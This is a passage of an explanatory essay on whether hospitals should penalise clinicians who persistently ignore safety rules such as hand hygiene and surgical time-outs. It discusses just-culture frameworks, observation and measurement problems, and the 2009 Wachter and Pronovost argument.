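# Should Clinicians Who Persistently Break Safety Rules Be Punished?

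## Two safety rules and the no-blame approach

Patient safety is the field of medicine concerned with harm caused by care itself, such as a wrong dose, an infection caught on the ward or an operation on the wrong knee. Since about 2000, most people in the field have taken a systems approach, explaining harm by the conditions in which clinicians work and trying to prevent it by changing those conditions rather than by correcting individuals alone. This came with a no-blame approach to discipline, under which a hospital does not punish individuals for errors, meaning unintended slips and mistakes, so that staff will report them and the hospital can fix their causes.

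In 2009 two American physicians, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals had carried the no-blame approach too far, and that clinicians who keep ignoring well-founded safety rules should face penalties. Two of their examples remain central to the dispute: cleaning one's hands before and after contact with a patient, and pausing before an operation to confirm that the team has the right patient and the right procedure. Whether penalties are justified depends largely on what exactly these rules require and how much power a hospital has over a doctor who ignores them.

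### Why hospitals stopped blaming

In *Personal accountability in healthcare* (2012), Wachter gave two reasons why the field had embraced no-blame, one substantive and one political. The first is that the idea is largely correct, because most errors are made by good people trying their best. If a nurse picks the wrong one of two look-alike vials stored side by side, her hospital does more good by moving the vials than by disciplining her, since the next tired nurse may otherwise make the same mistake. The field took this reasoning largely from the British psychologist James Reason and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It led hospitals to adopt computerised prescribing, bar codes, simpler and more standard procedures, and better-designed equipment.

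The political reason was the fear of lawsuits. Wachter wrote that American doctors immediately thought of malpractice suits when they heard the words "medical errors". Doctors who expect to be sued for admitting an error have good reason to keep quiet, and a hospital cannot fix a problem that nobody reports. He thought a promise not to blame doctors was the only hope of involving them in safety work.

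He also retold a story about Jeannette Ives-Erickson, a nursing leader at a large American teaching hospital. After a bad error, she would call the nurse into her office and ask one question, "Did you do this on purpose?" If the nurse said no, she took the blame herself because she was responsible for building safe systems. This is an attractive way to run a department, but it leaves open what she should do if the nurse says yes.

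On paper, American accreditation rules also do not require hospitals to excuse every error. The Joint Commission, a private body that inspects and accredits hospitals, requires hospital leaders to encourage internal reporting of failures without risk of retaliation. But a note in its *National Performance Goals* (2025) states that this requirement does not conflict with holding individuals accountable for errors due to negligence.

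### Hand hygiene

Hand hygiene means cleaning the hands, either with an alcohol-based rub or with soap and water, to remove germs or curb their growth. The standard account of when to do it is in the WHO's *Hand Hygiene Technical Reference Manual* (2009), which reduces a long list of situations to five moments:

1. before touching a patient;
2. before a clean or aseptic procedure, such as connecting an intravenous line;
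3. after a risk of exposure to body fluids;
4. after touching a patient;
5. after touching the patient's surroundings, such as a bed rail or a monitor.

Rubbing with alcohol, which takes 20 to 30 seconds, is the preferred method unless the hands are visibly dirty. In that case the clinician washes them, which takes 40 to 60 seconds. Gloves do not replace hand cleaning, so whenever one of the five moments applies, a clinician must clean her hands before putting gloves on and again after taking them off.

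Clinicians can meet several of these moments at once, so WHO distinguishes "indications" from "opportunities". An indication is a reason to clean one's hands. An opportunity is an occasion when at least one indication applies, and each opportunity requires one cleaning. A nurse who takes one patient's pulse and walks straight to the next bed to take another's has two indications, "after touching" the first patient and "before touching" the second, but one opportunity. A single hand rub between the beds satisfies both indications.

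The compliance rate is the share of opportunities that clinicians took:

Compliance (%) = (actions performed ÷ opportunities) × 100

In WHO's worked example, an observer identifies nine indications for hand cleaning, which combine into six opportunities. She sees four hand cleanings, but one does not count because it matches no indication. The compliance rate is therefore three out of six, or 50%.

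The observer is normally someone with clinical experience who stands openly near the bed with a form for about 20 minutes. She may record only what she can see. If she missed what a doctor did just before he approached a patient, she must leave that occasion out. She should also avoid observing emergencies, because they do not reflect ordinary care. WHO advises observing about 200 opportunities for each ward or professional group in each period to allow a reliable comparison over time.

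This method measures groups. WHO recommends that observers normally work anonymously and that hospitals not use the results for "administrative evaluation of staff", though it allows observers to identify individuals for teaching. In a ward with 60% compliance, 40% of the staff might never clean their hands, or everyone might forget two times in five. Wachter and Pronovost would want to penalise people only in the first case.

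### The time-out

The second rule, for the operating room, is to take a time-out, a pause in which the team confirms the patient, procedure and site immediately before the incision or the start of any other invasive procedure. It comes from the Joint Commission's Universal Protocol, a set of precautions against operating on the wrong person or the wrong part of the body. The Joint Commission's current requirements keep the protocol's three steps in the same order. First, the hospital verifies the documents, images and equipment for the case. Then a practitioner who will be present at the operation marks the site on the skin in a way that will survive washing and draping. The time-out comes last, before a mistake in either earlier step can harm the patient.

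A designated member of the team starts the time-out. Everyone who will take part in the procedure from the beginning must join in: the surgeon, the anaesthesia staff, the circulating nurse and the operating room technician. They must agree on at least the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. If a second surgeon takes over for a second procedure on the same patient, the team holds another time-out. The hospital must document each time-out but can choose how. A ticked box is weak evidence that the surgeon stopped what he was doing and listened.

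The two rules differ in how often they apply and who sees them broken, which matters for discipline. Clinicians should clean their hands many times a shift, and often nobody is watching when they fail to. A time-out happens once per procedure and involves the whole team, so a surgeon who refuses to stop for it is seen by colleagues, most of them junior.

### How often clinicians comply

When Wachter and Pronovost made their proposal, hand hygiene rates at most hospitals were between 30 and 70%. Wachter wrote on The Health Care Blog (2009) that it was "a near-miracle" when they topped 80%. Rates in published research from the period were, if anything, lower. In *Systematic Review of Studies on Compliance with Hand Hygiene Guidelines*, Erasmus, Daha and colleagues (2015) reviewed 96 studies published before 2009 and found a median rate of 40%. Physicians complied on 32% of occasions and nurses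 on 48%. Staff cleaned their hands far more often after touching a patient (47%) than before (21%), although cleaning beforehand is what protects the patient they are about to touch. The reviewers judged many of the studies to be poor. Two thirds of the studies came from intensive care, where rates were lower than elsewhere, so the median probably understates compliance on ordinary wards.

Official rates are now much higher in some countries. Australia audits its hospitals three times a year against a national benchmark of 80%, and the latest national rate is 86.8%, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2026). Doctors still have a lower rate than nurses. In the audit of July to October 2023, which covered more than 700,000 hand hygiene moments, nurses reached 89.2% and doctors 76.2%, according to the Commission's *World Hand Hygiene Day* (2024). The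 available figures for the United States are rougher. Infection Control Today, citing a 2019 WHO study, reported that rates in hospitals there and in other rich countries were often above 60% but rarely above 70%.

These numbers may be unreliable because clinicians behave differently when they know that someone is watching, a tendency known as the Hawthorne effect. A German study, *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026), measured this effect in an intensive care unit fitted with hand-rub dispensers that logged every use. On ten mornings, a trained student also watched two of the rooms openly and recorded compliance of 70%. The dispensers logged 3.9 uses per patient per hour while she was there, compared with 2.6 in the same rooms on mornings when she was not. Usage fell back to its old level as soon as she left.

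Rahe and colleagues estimated from this that true compliance was about 53%. It is unclear how they arrived at a reduction of 24%, since a fall from 3.9 to 2.6 is a third, which would put the unwatched rate nearer 47%. The study also covered only morning shifts in one sixteen-bed unit. Still, a hygiene specialist whom the staff knew well had for years recorded rates of 80 to 85% in the same unit. If national auditors have a similar effect on the people they watch, the true rate of hand cleaning could be well below a reported rate in the high eighties, and the improvement since 2009 may be smaller than it looks.

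Accreditors have asked hospitals for effort more than for results. The Joint Commission introduced a hand hygiene goal in 2004, and for years its inspectors faulted hospitals for lacking an improvement programme or making no progress with it. In January 2018, inspectors began to cite the hospital, not the clinician, whenever they saw anyone fail to clean their hands during direct patient care, according to *The Joint Commission now cites individual hand hygiene noncompliance as deficiency* in Becker's Hospital Review.

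A new set of goals took effect in January 2026 and, according to OR Manager (2025), reorganised the old requirements without adding any. Hospitals must run a programme that follows the hand hygiene guidelines of either WHO or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and must set goals for improving compliance. The requirement does not specify a minimum compliance rate, and the Joint Commission lets each hospital decide what to do about a doctor who will not comply.

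### Privileges, and who employs the doctor

For a long time American hospitals did very little about such doctors, largely because of the terms on which the doctors worked there. A doctor can work in a hospital without being its employee, but she needs privileges, which are the hospital's permission to treat patients there. The hospital can suspend them, and this is a serious threat to a surgeon because she cannot operate without an operating room.

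Hospitals did threaten penalties for other lapses. Wachter wrote on The Health Care Blog that his own hospital would suspend him from the medical staff if he failed to sign his discharge dictations, the summaries doctors record when a patient goes home, but would do nothing if he chose not to clean his hands for five years.

He later attributed this reluctance to money. Most US physicians were self-employed and brought their patients, and the revenue from those patients, to whichever hospital they preferred, so hospital executives saw it as their job to attract doctors. A doctor who disliked one hospital's rules could threaten to move to another, and few executives wanted to take that risk. Nurses had no such leverage because they were employees. Some hospitals disciplined nurses but not physicians for reckless behaviour, which Wachter called "clear evidence of a double standard".

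The employment figures for the period support his claim. *Updated Data on Physician Practice Arrangements* (Kane, 2015), an analysis for the American Medical Association (AMA), reports that only 16% of US physicians worked directly for a hospital or in a practice at least partly owned by one in 2007 and 2008. By 2012 the share was 29%. In the AMA's 2024 survey, 34.5% of physicians were in hospital-owned practices and another 12.2% worked directly for a hospital, nearly 47% in total, as summarised in *Smaller share of doctors in private practice than ever before* (Garvey, 2025). The share in practices wholly owned by physicians fell from 60.1% in 2012 to 42.2% in 2024.

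The Physicians Advocacy Institute's *PAI-Avalere Health Report on Physician Employment Trends and Practice Acquisitions* (2026) gives a higher estimate, with 59.7% of physicians employed by hospitals in January 2026 and a further 22.3% by other corporations, such as insurers and private equity firms. The institute campaigns on behalf of physicians, and its corporate figure may be too high. Becker's ASC Review's *Only 1 in 5 physicians is independent* noted that the method can mistake a doctor-owned company for an outside owner. The two counts of hospital employment differ by about thirteen points, but both are at least roughly three times the level of 2007 and 2008.

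So the obstacle Wachter described has shrunk. A hospital can cut the salary of a doctor it employs, and a doctor on a contract cannot take her patients to another hospital as easily as one who owns her practice. But the shift from private practice to employment has gone least far among some of the doctors who take part in time-outs. In the AMA's 2024 survey, 54% of orthopaedic surgeons were in private practice, as were about half of those in the smaller surgical specialties and 46.4% of anaesthesiologists. A surgeon who brings in many operations is also valuable to a hospital whether or not it employs her.

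## What counts as a persistent violation, and how one is shown

A hospital that can suspend a doctor still has to decide whether his conduct deserves it. A missed hand cleaning looks the same on an observer's form whether the doctor forgot, was rushing to another patient or thinks the rule is pointless. Safety specialists have devised several schemes for telling these cases apart. The schemes mostly agree, but they differ on clinicians who skip a rule out of habit and see no danger in it. Applying any of them requires evidence of what a clinician usually does, which is hard to get because people behave differently when watched.

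### Error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness

The best-known scheme in American hospitals comes from David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who worked in aviation safety before he turned to health care. He explained it to Wachter in an interview for a US government patient-safety website, AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). It has three categories:

- Human error is inadvertent. Marx compared it to drifting above the speed limit without noticing.
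- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose risk the person does not see or believes to be justified, as when a nurse skips an identity check because she already knows the patient.
- Reckless behaviour is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A drunk driver does not want to hit anyone, but he chooses to put other people in danger.

Marx wanted managers to coach people out of at-risk behaviour and to punish only recklessness. This exempts most dangerous conduct from discipline. He thought recklessness was rare in health care, and said nurse managers named at-risk behaviour as the biggest source of harm.

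In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, an earlier primer for hospital executives, Marx (2001) used four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation. Negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. A knowing violation means choosing to break a known rule, and Marx insisted that it need not be reckless. He illustrated this with two blood transfusion cases.

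In one case, a technician who draws blood knows she must label the tubes at the bedside. The patient is complaining about the bright lights, so the technician turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, where she picks up someone else's tube by mistake. The patient later has a moderately severe reaction to the wrong blood. In the other case, a laboratory worker needs a second person to check a unit of blood before it goes out. The only person available is a supervisor she dislikes, so she forges an absent colleague's initials. The blood is correct and nobody is hurt.

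Both women knowingly broke a rule. Marx classed only the forger as reckless, because she knew what the second check was for and skipped it for a bad reason, while the first technician saw no serious danger in walking down the corridor. So the forger deserves discipline, even though only the first technician's act hurt anyone.

Many employers have instead based discipline largely on how much harm an error caused. Marx described a Texas hospital that gave nurses points for medication errors and could dismiss anyone who collected more than 55. An error that did no harm added 5 points for its outcome, and one that killed the patient added 70. A careful nurse could therefore lose her job over one unlucky mistake, while an intoxicated nurse whose patient came to no harm might receive only coaching or a written warning.

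### Reason's decision tree and the substitution test

Marx was building on James Reason, whose work had also inspired the no-blame approach, although Reason never supported a complete amnesty. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) argued for what he called a just culture, in which staff can report mistakes safely but know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. He thought perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts were blameless, and he wanted sanctions for the rest, in some cases severe ones.

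He favoured dismissal more for the sake of the offender's colleagues than to reform the offender. Punishment long after the act, he wrote, generally fails to improve behaviour and breeds resentment. But front-line workers know who the "habitual rule-benders" are, and he argued that seeing them go unpunished every day damages morale and makes the disciplinary system look like a sham. Dismissing them also protects their colleagues, who are often most exposed to the danger.

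To find the line, Reason drew up a decision tree for judging an act that has contributed to an accident or a near miss. Simplified, it asks these questions in order:

1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or drugs without authorisation?
3. Was the person knowingly breaking a safe operating procedure? If so, was the procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct? Breaking a good procedure is a "possible reckless violation", while a bad procedure puts the fault mainly with the system.
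4. If there was no knowing violation, does the act pass the substitution test?
5. If it passes, does the person have a history of unsafe acts?

Neil Johnston proposed the substitution test, in which the judge imagines the person replaced by someone from the same line of work with similar qualifications and experience. The judge then considers whether the replacement would have acted differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If the answer is probably no, blame serves no purpose. Reason suggested also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure that they would not have done the same.

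A person can fail the test without being to blame. The technician whose bad wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London worked in a way that a properly trained colleague would not have. But he was largely self-taught and inadequately supervised, so Reason blamed the railway.

Allan Frankel and Michael Leonard, two American safety experts, reduced the inquiry to four questions, which Wachter sets out in his 2012 paper. Was the person knowingly impaired? Did the person consciously decide to do something unsafe? Would people of similar training and experience be likely to make the same mistake in the same circumstances? Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? Punishment may be warranted if the answer to the third question is no, or if the answer to any of the others is yes.

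### The habitual shortcut

Suppose a surgeon has skipped the time-out for years. He has never operated on the wrong side of a patient, and he honestly believes the pause wastes everybody's time.

Under Marx's definitions, this is at-risk behaviour because the surgeon sees no real danger, so his hospital should coach him. Reason's tree leads towards punishment, because the surgeon is knowingly breaking a procedure that is available, workable and correct. But Reason added that someone must then ask whether the conduct was legally reckless, which he defined as taking a deliberate and unjustifiable risk that is foreseeable and likely, though not certain, to end badly. Any surgeon can foresee an operation on the wrong knee, but such operations are rare even without a time-out, so he could argue that a bad outcome was never likely. He fares worse on Frankel and Leonard's four questions. Two of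 the answers count against him, because he decided to skip the check and has done so many times before.

The schemes disagree about a doctor who walks past the hand-rub dispenser without thinking about it. Reason made an exception for routine shortcuts that have become largely automatic, because they no longer involve a conscious decision. He cited the psychologist Willem Albert Wagenaar, who distinguished people who take risks deliberately from people who run them out of habit. Once the habit has formed, teaching people about the risk does little good, and supervisors have to correct them on the spot. On Reason's tree, such a doctor moves on to the substitution test, and a history of similar lapses leads to retraining or advice about a change of job but does not make the latest lapse more blameworthy. Frankel and Leonard, by contrast, treat that history as a possible ground for punishment.

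Reason's leniency makes sense for the histories he had in mind, those of absent-minded people. Some people make more slips than others, and punishing them will not improve their memory. A history of breaking one particular rule is different evidence, especially if the person follows other rules well enough. Some institutions give such a history a lot of weight. The decision tree described in Cleveland Clinic's *Nurse leaders have meaningful role in ensuring a just culture* includes a question about whether an act is part of a pattern of repeated risky behaviour. US aviation regulators waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own violations, but the waiver that Reason quotes excludes deliberate violations and any pilot with another violation on record in the previous five years.

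Warnings can remove much of the difference between the schemes. For the purpose of penalties, a persistent violation is repeated violation of the same rule after training, warning and counselling. Once a department head has shown the surgeon the evidence and told him to stop, the surgeon cannot plead that he forgot the rule or that nobody had explained it. But he can still sincerely disbelieve the evidence, and on a strict reading of Marx's categories his behaviour then remains merely "at-risk", however many times his boss warns him.

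In the AHRQ PSNet interview, Wachter asked Marx about clinicians who keep omitting hand hygiene, time-outs or identity checks despite what they know or have been told. Marx replied that a hospital cannot make conduct reckless just by declaring it so, because the local culture decides what counts as reckless. Everyone would call a surgeon who operated without scrubbing reckless, but the same surgeon might clean his hands only half the time on his ward round and nobody would mention it. Marx said a hospital could declare that skipping a time-out is reckless, but if it then ignored surgeons who skipped it, the practice would drift back to being at-risk behavior.

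This is realistic about hospitals, but it is nearly circular, since the hospital may punish only reckless conduct, and the conduct counts as reckless only where the hospital is known to act on it. In practice, the hospital can avoid this problem by announcing that from a certain date it will treat repeated refusal as grounds for a penalty, and then applying this to everyone. After that, the surgeon's private opinion of the rule matters less, because he knows that the rule binds him and has had a chance to argue against it.

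People classify the same conduct differently even with agreed definitions. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed short videos of safety incidents to 449 people in Spain, including clinicians, managers, journalists and members of patient associations, who classed each act as honest error, at-risk behaviour or reckless behaviour. Participants matched the researchers' classification only 48.4% of the time, while guessing would have matched it about a third of the time. Agreement was higher for reckless behaviour, at 67.4%.

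The researchers' answers were a consensus rather than an established standard. The researchers also excluded anyone who had served on a patient safety or just culture committee, so a trained panel might do better. But the conditions were easier in one respect, because none of the videos ended in a death, and a death could have pushed the judgements towards blame.

### Four cases

No scheme would punish a doctor who forgets to clean her hands once. She meant to do it, and most of her colleagues have forgotten too, so she passes the substitution test. The answer is much the same if she skipped it on purpose because a patient was falling out of bed, since Marx accepted that some knowing violations are right.

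Even if a doctor never cleans his hands, his hospital needs to know more before it can punish him. If he has worked for years on a ward where nobody mentioned it, the hospital has tolerated his habit and should begin by telling him to change it. If he has had the training, has a dispenser beside every bed and has ignored two warnings, he has consciously decided to break a workable rule. Reason's tree and Frankel and Leonard's questions both allow a penalty then. So does Marx's scheme, provided the hospital treats other doctors the same way.

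The neurologist in Wachter's 2012 paper is harder to classify. A 36-year-old man hit his head playing basketball and went to a small rural hospital with a violent headache and dizziness. The emergency doctor there had no brain scanner and feared bleeding, so she asked the neurologist, who worked at the regional hospital a few hundred miles away, to accept the patient. He refused, saying it sounded like a harmless form of vertigo. The next morning the patient was clearly worse, but the neurologist refused again.

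On the third day another doctor at the regional hospital agreed to take the patient. The hospital missed a subtle sign on his scan. That night he was moaning and yelling, and staff had to restrain him. The doctor in charge rang the neurologist at home, who said he would see the patient in the morning. By then the patient had died of a stroke caused by a torn artery at the back of the brain.

Wachter thought that the system could have done better but that the refusal to come in "seems like a personal failing". The substitution test supports Wachter's view more strongly with each call. Many neurologists working from a second-hand description might have given the same advice after the first call, but far fewer would have stayed at home on the last night. It is less clear that the neurologist was reckless, because he apparently believed his own diagnosis, and it is hard to judge what he should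 have known without being swayed by the death.

However, he was not a persistent violator. Wachter names no specific rule he broke and no earlier warning he ignored. All his refusals concerned one patient and followed from one wrong diagnosis. A hospital should review his competence and his willingness to come in when on call, but a penalty for repeatedly breaking a safety rule would not address what he did wrong.

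RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, made a fatal error in December 2017. She had to give a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, a sedative before a scan. She typed "VE", for the brand name Versed, into an electronic medicine cabinet that listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When she could not find it, she used an override that unlocked many more drugs, typed the same letters and took the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She looked at the back of the vial for the mixing instructions but did not check the name on the front. Murphey went into cardiac arrest and died the next day.

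Vaught admitted her mistakes to colleagues and investigators. The hospital fired her, and the state nursing board later revoked her licence. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult but acquitted her of reckless homicide. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Vaught's conduct falls into more than one category. Picking the wrong drug was an error. The override was deliberate, and prosecutors called it reckless, but Vaught testified that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days. That makes the override at-risk behaviour at most. Her failure to read the label is the hardest part to excuse, because the cabinet did not stop her from reading it and many nurses would have looked. Whether it was a lapse or a shortcut depends on whether she forgot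 to read the label or chose not to.

The jury in effect found Vaught negligent, meaning that she failed to notice a danger she should have noticed. Marx leaned against disciplining negligent staff because he thought hospitals gained more by learning from them. Under the Texas points system, by contrast, Murphey's death alone would have put Vaught over the limit for dismissal. The charges concerned a single event, so on those facts a policy of penalising people who ignore repeated warnings would not have applied to her. Nurses may still doubt that such a policy would spare them after a single error. Even before the verdict, they feared being blamed individually for system failures, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022).

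### Watching individuals

Proving that a violation is persistent requires a record of one person's behaviour. WHO's method was designed to measure groups, and its observers work openly. Hospitals can also use covert observers or electronic systems that log the use of soap and hand rub.

The main problem with open observation is that it changes the behavior it measures, as Rahe and colleagues found in their German intensive care unit. Staff there had just had extra training, and the researchers conclude that the staff knew exactly what to do but did it only when somebody was recording them. An observer therefore seems to remind staff and put mild social pressure on them, but to teach them little. The pressure may also affect staff in neighboring rooms. During the observer's visits, staff in the two adjacent rooms used the dispensers 3.1 times per patient per hour, compared with 2.6 in the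 observed rooms on days without her, although that difference could be chance.

An expert group's review, *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, lists three conditions that influence the effect: many opportunities to clean one's hands, low initial compliance, and an easy task. All three apply to a persistent violator on a ward with a dispenser at every bed. He has the most room to improve for 20 minutes, and doing so takes almost no effort.

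*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* suggests how large the gap between observed and unobserved compliance can be. Researchers fitted two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo with infrared sensors. When human observers and sensors covered the same period, the observers recorded compliance of 64.7% and the sensors a reasonably close 70.6%. With no observer present, the sensors recorded 40.3% over more than 26,000 hand hygiene opportunities.

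Not every hospital shows this pattern. Zand, Sanaei and colleagues compared open and covert observation in nine intensive care units of an Iranian hospital (*Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence*, 2025). Open observers recorded 58.4% compliance and covert observers 60.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Doctors' compliance was higher under covert observation.

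The two groups of observers may have counted differently, so the result doesn't establish that watching made no difference there. Infection control staff observed openly and came only in the daytime, while nurses from the same units counted covertly during their own day and night shifts, alongside their usual work. Zand and colleagues suggest that intensive care staff are so used to observation that they no longer react to it. They also wonder whether unfamiliar people aroused suspicion, but this hardly fits, because the covert observers already worked on the units. They note that their result contradicts earlier research, including a 2019 meta-analysis in which open observation overstated compliance by 15 to 20%.

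Covert observation captures more natural behaviour, but it has drawbacks. Staff who discover that a colleague has been secretly keeping notes on them may stop trusting her. In a trial in Burkina Faso and Mali, *Baseline Characteristics of a Cluster Randomized Controlled Trial Targeting Hand Hygiene*, researchers discussed covert observation with local health workers beforehand to find a way to do it without violating their trust, even though the research threatened nobody's job. A secret record is also difficult to contest, because a doctor is unlikely to remember what he did at a particular bedside three weeks earlier.

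Electronic systems can run day and night, but many cannot identify anyone. The German dispensers counted uses per room without recording whether the user was a doctor or a visitor. Badges solve this by linking each hand cleaning to the wearer. Patel, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of a Badge-Based Automated Hand Hygiene Monitoring System*, tested one such system on four units of two Chicago-area hospitals. After the team fixed an installation fault, the system was 99.7% accurate in a scripted test. In ordinary use, its accuracy fell to 91% when checked against human observers. It was less accurate in intensive care (84% and 87%) than on general wards (95% and 97%).

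An accuracy of 91% is good enough for tracking a ward's progress but may not be for punishing individuals, particularly if the errors tend to count against the wearer. Wearing the badge was also voluntary, and some staff stopped. A hospital that used badges for discipline would have to make them compulsory, because the staff who broke the rules most would have the strongest reason not to wear them. *Changes in Alcohol-Based Handrub Usage Among Hospital Staff* (2026) notes that sensors may also fail to capture technique or timing, and recommends them as a supplement to human observation.

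For disciplinary purposes, open observation has the underrated advantage that its bias mostly favours the clinician. A doctor who fails to clean his hands when he knows he is being watched probably does no better when he is alone. Open observers will miss many violators, but they will seldom mistake a conscientious doctor for one.

### How many misses are enough

Suppose a hospital penalises anyone whom observers see miss three hand cleanings. Whether a clinician is penalised would then depend heavily on how often the observers happened to look.

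Take a clinician who complies 95% of the time, which is far better than most. If each observation is independent of the others, the chance of exactly *k* misses in *n* observations is given by the binomial formula, where *m* is the chance of a miss on any one occasion:

P(*k* misses) = C(*n*, *k*) × *m*^*k* × (1 − *m*)^(*n* − *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* occasions out of *n*. With *m* = 0.05 and 30 observations, the chance of no misses is 21.5%, of one miss 33.9% and of two misses 25.9%. These add up to about 81%, so she has a 19% chance of three or more misses, and therefore of a penalty. After 60 observations, her chance of a penalty is 58%. A colleague who complies only half the time has a 50% chance of avoiding a penalty if observers have seen just five occasions.

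A rule based on the compliance rate works much better. For example, the hospital could act only when a clinician's rate falls below 70% over 30 observations, meaning she cleaned her hands 20 times or fewer.

| Rule | True compliance | Observations | Chance that the rule catches the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three misses | 95% | 30 | 19% |
| Three misses | 95% | 60 | 58% |
| Three misses | 50% | 5 | 50% |
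| Rate below 70% | 95% | 30 | about one in a million |
| Rate below 70% | 50% | 30 | 98% |

The rate rule is less decisive about clinicians with middling compliance. Each round of observation would flag about 6% of those who truly comply 80% of the time. In a hospital with 200 such doctors, that is about 12 wrongly flagged per round. Requiring a second bad round, after a warning, would reduce that 6% to about 0.4% and still catch 96% of those who comply half the time and don't change after the warning. The second round also shows whether the violation continued despite the warning, which is what makes it persistent.

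Measurement problems affect the two rules differently. If a badge system wrongly recorded a miss on 9% of occasions, a doctor who never missed would have about a 51% chance of collecting three misses in 30 observations. The rate rule would almost never flag him. But the rate rule is affected more when doctors know they are being watched. If a doctor behaved as the German unit did, with a true rate of 53% that rose to 70% under observation, an open observer using the rate rule would catch him only about 41% of the time.

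All these figures assume that observations are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. In practice misses cluster. *High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments* (2026) found lower compliance on crowded wards. A doctor might comply 95% of the time on nine days out of ten, but only 50% on the tenth, when the ward is overfull. Her overall rate is about 90%, but if an observer collects all 30 observations on that tenth day, the rule will catch her 98% of the time. So the hospital should spread its observations over different days, shifts and wards, and record how busy each one was.

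Persistent refusal to take part in time-outs takes less calculation to show, because the whole team sees each refusal. Someone has usually just asked the surgeon to stop, so there is little doubt that the refusal was deliberate. Two or three documented refusals after a warning are stronger evidence than dozens of missed hand cleanings, but it is hard to get a junior nurse to document them.

### Who decides, and what the clinician can answer

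Because the categories depend on what was reasonable in the circumstances, people who know the work have to apply them. Reason proposed a "jury" of the person's peers to judge whether a procedure was workable and whether others would have made the same mistake. He also described Marx's system, which gave airline disciplinary boards a fixed series of questions so they would treat similar cases alike. Several US airlines used it for maintenance staff, with the backing of the machinists' union.

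Doctors have been poor at judging each other. Wachter pointed out that, because medicine is so specialised, a reviewer is likely to be a colleague or competitor of the person under review. In a 2010 survey he cites, more than two thirds of physicians thought they had a duty to report an impaired or incompetent colleague, but a third of those who knew of one had failed to do so. A panel reviewing a surgeon therefore needs some members from outside his department, and since the rule protects everyone on the team, it makes sense to include a nurse.

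The panel should also apply one standard to every profession. Marx told AHRQ PSNet that when his firm surveyed hospital staff about a clinician who had skipped hand hygiene, the answers differed radically depending on whether the clinician was a doctor or a nurse. A simple safeguard is to keep the clinician's name and profession and the patient's outcome out of the file until the panel has classified the conduct.

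Wachter and Pronovost would hold clinicians accountable only if the clinicians understood which behaviours could lead to penalties and the hospital audited them fairly and transparently. For hand hygiene, this means the hospital should tell staff in advance what compliance rate will trigger action, how many observations the rate will be based on, and how it will collect them. After a poor audit result, the clinician should get a written warning with the figures and enough time to improve before the next audit.

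The written policy also has to match the principles. ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior* warns that hospital leaders often define the categories correctly while their personnel policies create an unjust disciplinary process. A handbook that prescribes a warning for any violation and dismissal for the third sets the penalty before a panel can ask why the violation happened.

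At the hearing, the clinician needs to see the individual observations as well as the final percentage. He may be able to show that the observer could not see the dispenser outside the room, that his badge was faulty, or that most of the misses came from one very difficult night. He should also be able to explain why he departed from the rule, and to appeal to people who took no part in the first decision.

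American law already pushes hospitals in this direction when a doctor's privileges are at stake. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects hospitals from many damages claims over such decisions if, among other things, they gave the doctor adequate notice and a fair hearing. Under the Act's standard procedure, he has at least 30 days to request the hearing, may bring a lawyer and question witnesses, and does not have to face a panel of his direct economic competitors. The Act was written for physicians, so a nurse facing dismissal for the same violation has to rely on her contract, her union or the hospital's own rules.

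## The 2009 argument for penalties

When Wachter and Pronovost published their article in October 2009, neither had come across a hospital that enforced meaningful penalties for habitually ignoring safety rules. Two earlier essays had discussed how much of the problem the systems approach could explain and how much was up to the individual.

### Goldmann and Christakis

The physician Donald Goldmann (2006), in *System Failure versus Personal Accountability*, used hand hygiene to raise the question. He thought many hospitals had not done their share, because they had no programme to make sure that caregivers had learned the technique properly, including how much alcohol to use, how long to rub and which parts of the hand most need covering. A doctor who cleans his hands badly because nobody showed him how is not defying a rule, and it would be unfair to punish him.

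In *Don't Just Blame the System*, Nicholas Christakis (2008), a physician and sociologist at Harvard, made a more philosophical complaint. He accepted that the systems approach had done a great deal of good, and credited computerised drug ordering alone with saving thousands of lives. But he thought the approach was "conveniently self exculpatory", because it excused both individual doctors and the whole profession when a patient came to harm. He asked how it would comfort a patient with a surgical instrument left inside her to know that experts recommend counting the instruments.

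He also noticed that most doctors he knew still blamed themselves when things went wrong, even if they were not at fault. He thought this was because doctors want credit when a patient recovers, so they cannot consistently blame failures on the computer system or the drug packaging.

Christakis proposed no penalties. He wanted doctors to recover a sense of personal responsibility, and he believed they wanted this too. That sense of responsibility would probably do little for hand hygiene, because the guilt he describes arises when a doctor sees a patient come to harm, and a doctor who carries an infection from one bed to the next usually never finds out.

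### The argument premise by premise

Wachter and Pronovost (2009), in *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*, went further and asked hospitals to punish. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The practice prevents serious harm to patients.
2. The hospital has made the practice easy to carry out.
3. Education and persuasion have stopped improving compliance.
4. Clinicians who refuse face no consequence.
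5. Penalties would improve compliance.
6. If milder measures have failed and a penalty would work, a hospital ought to penalise clinicians who keep exposing patients to serious harm that they could easily avoid.
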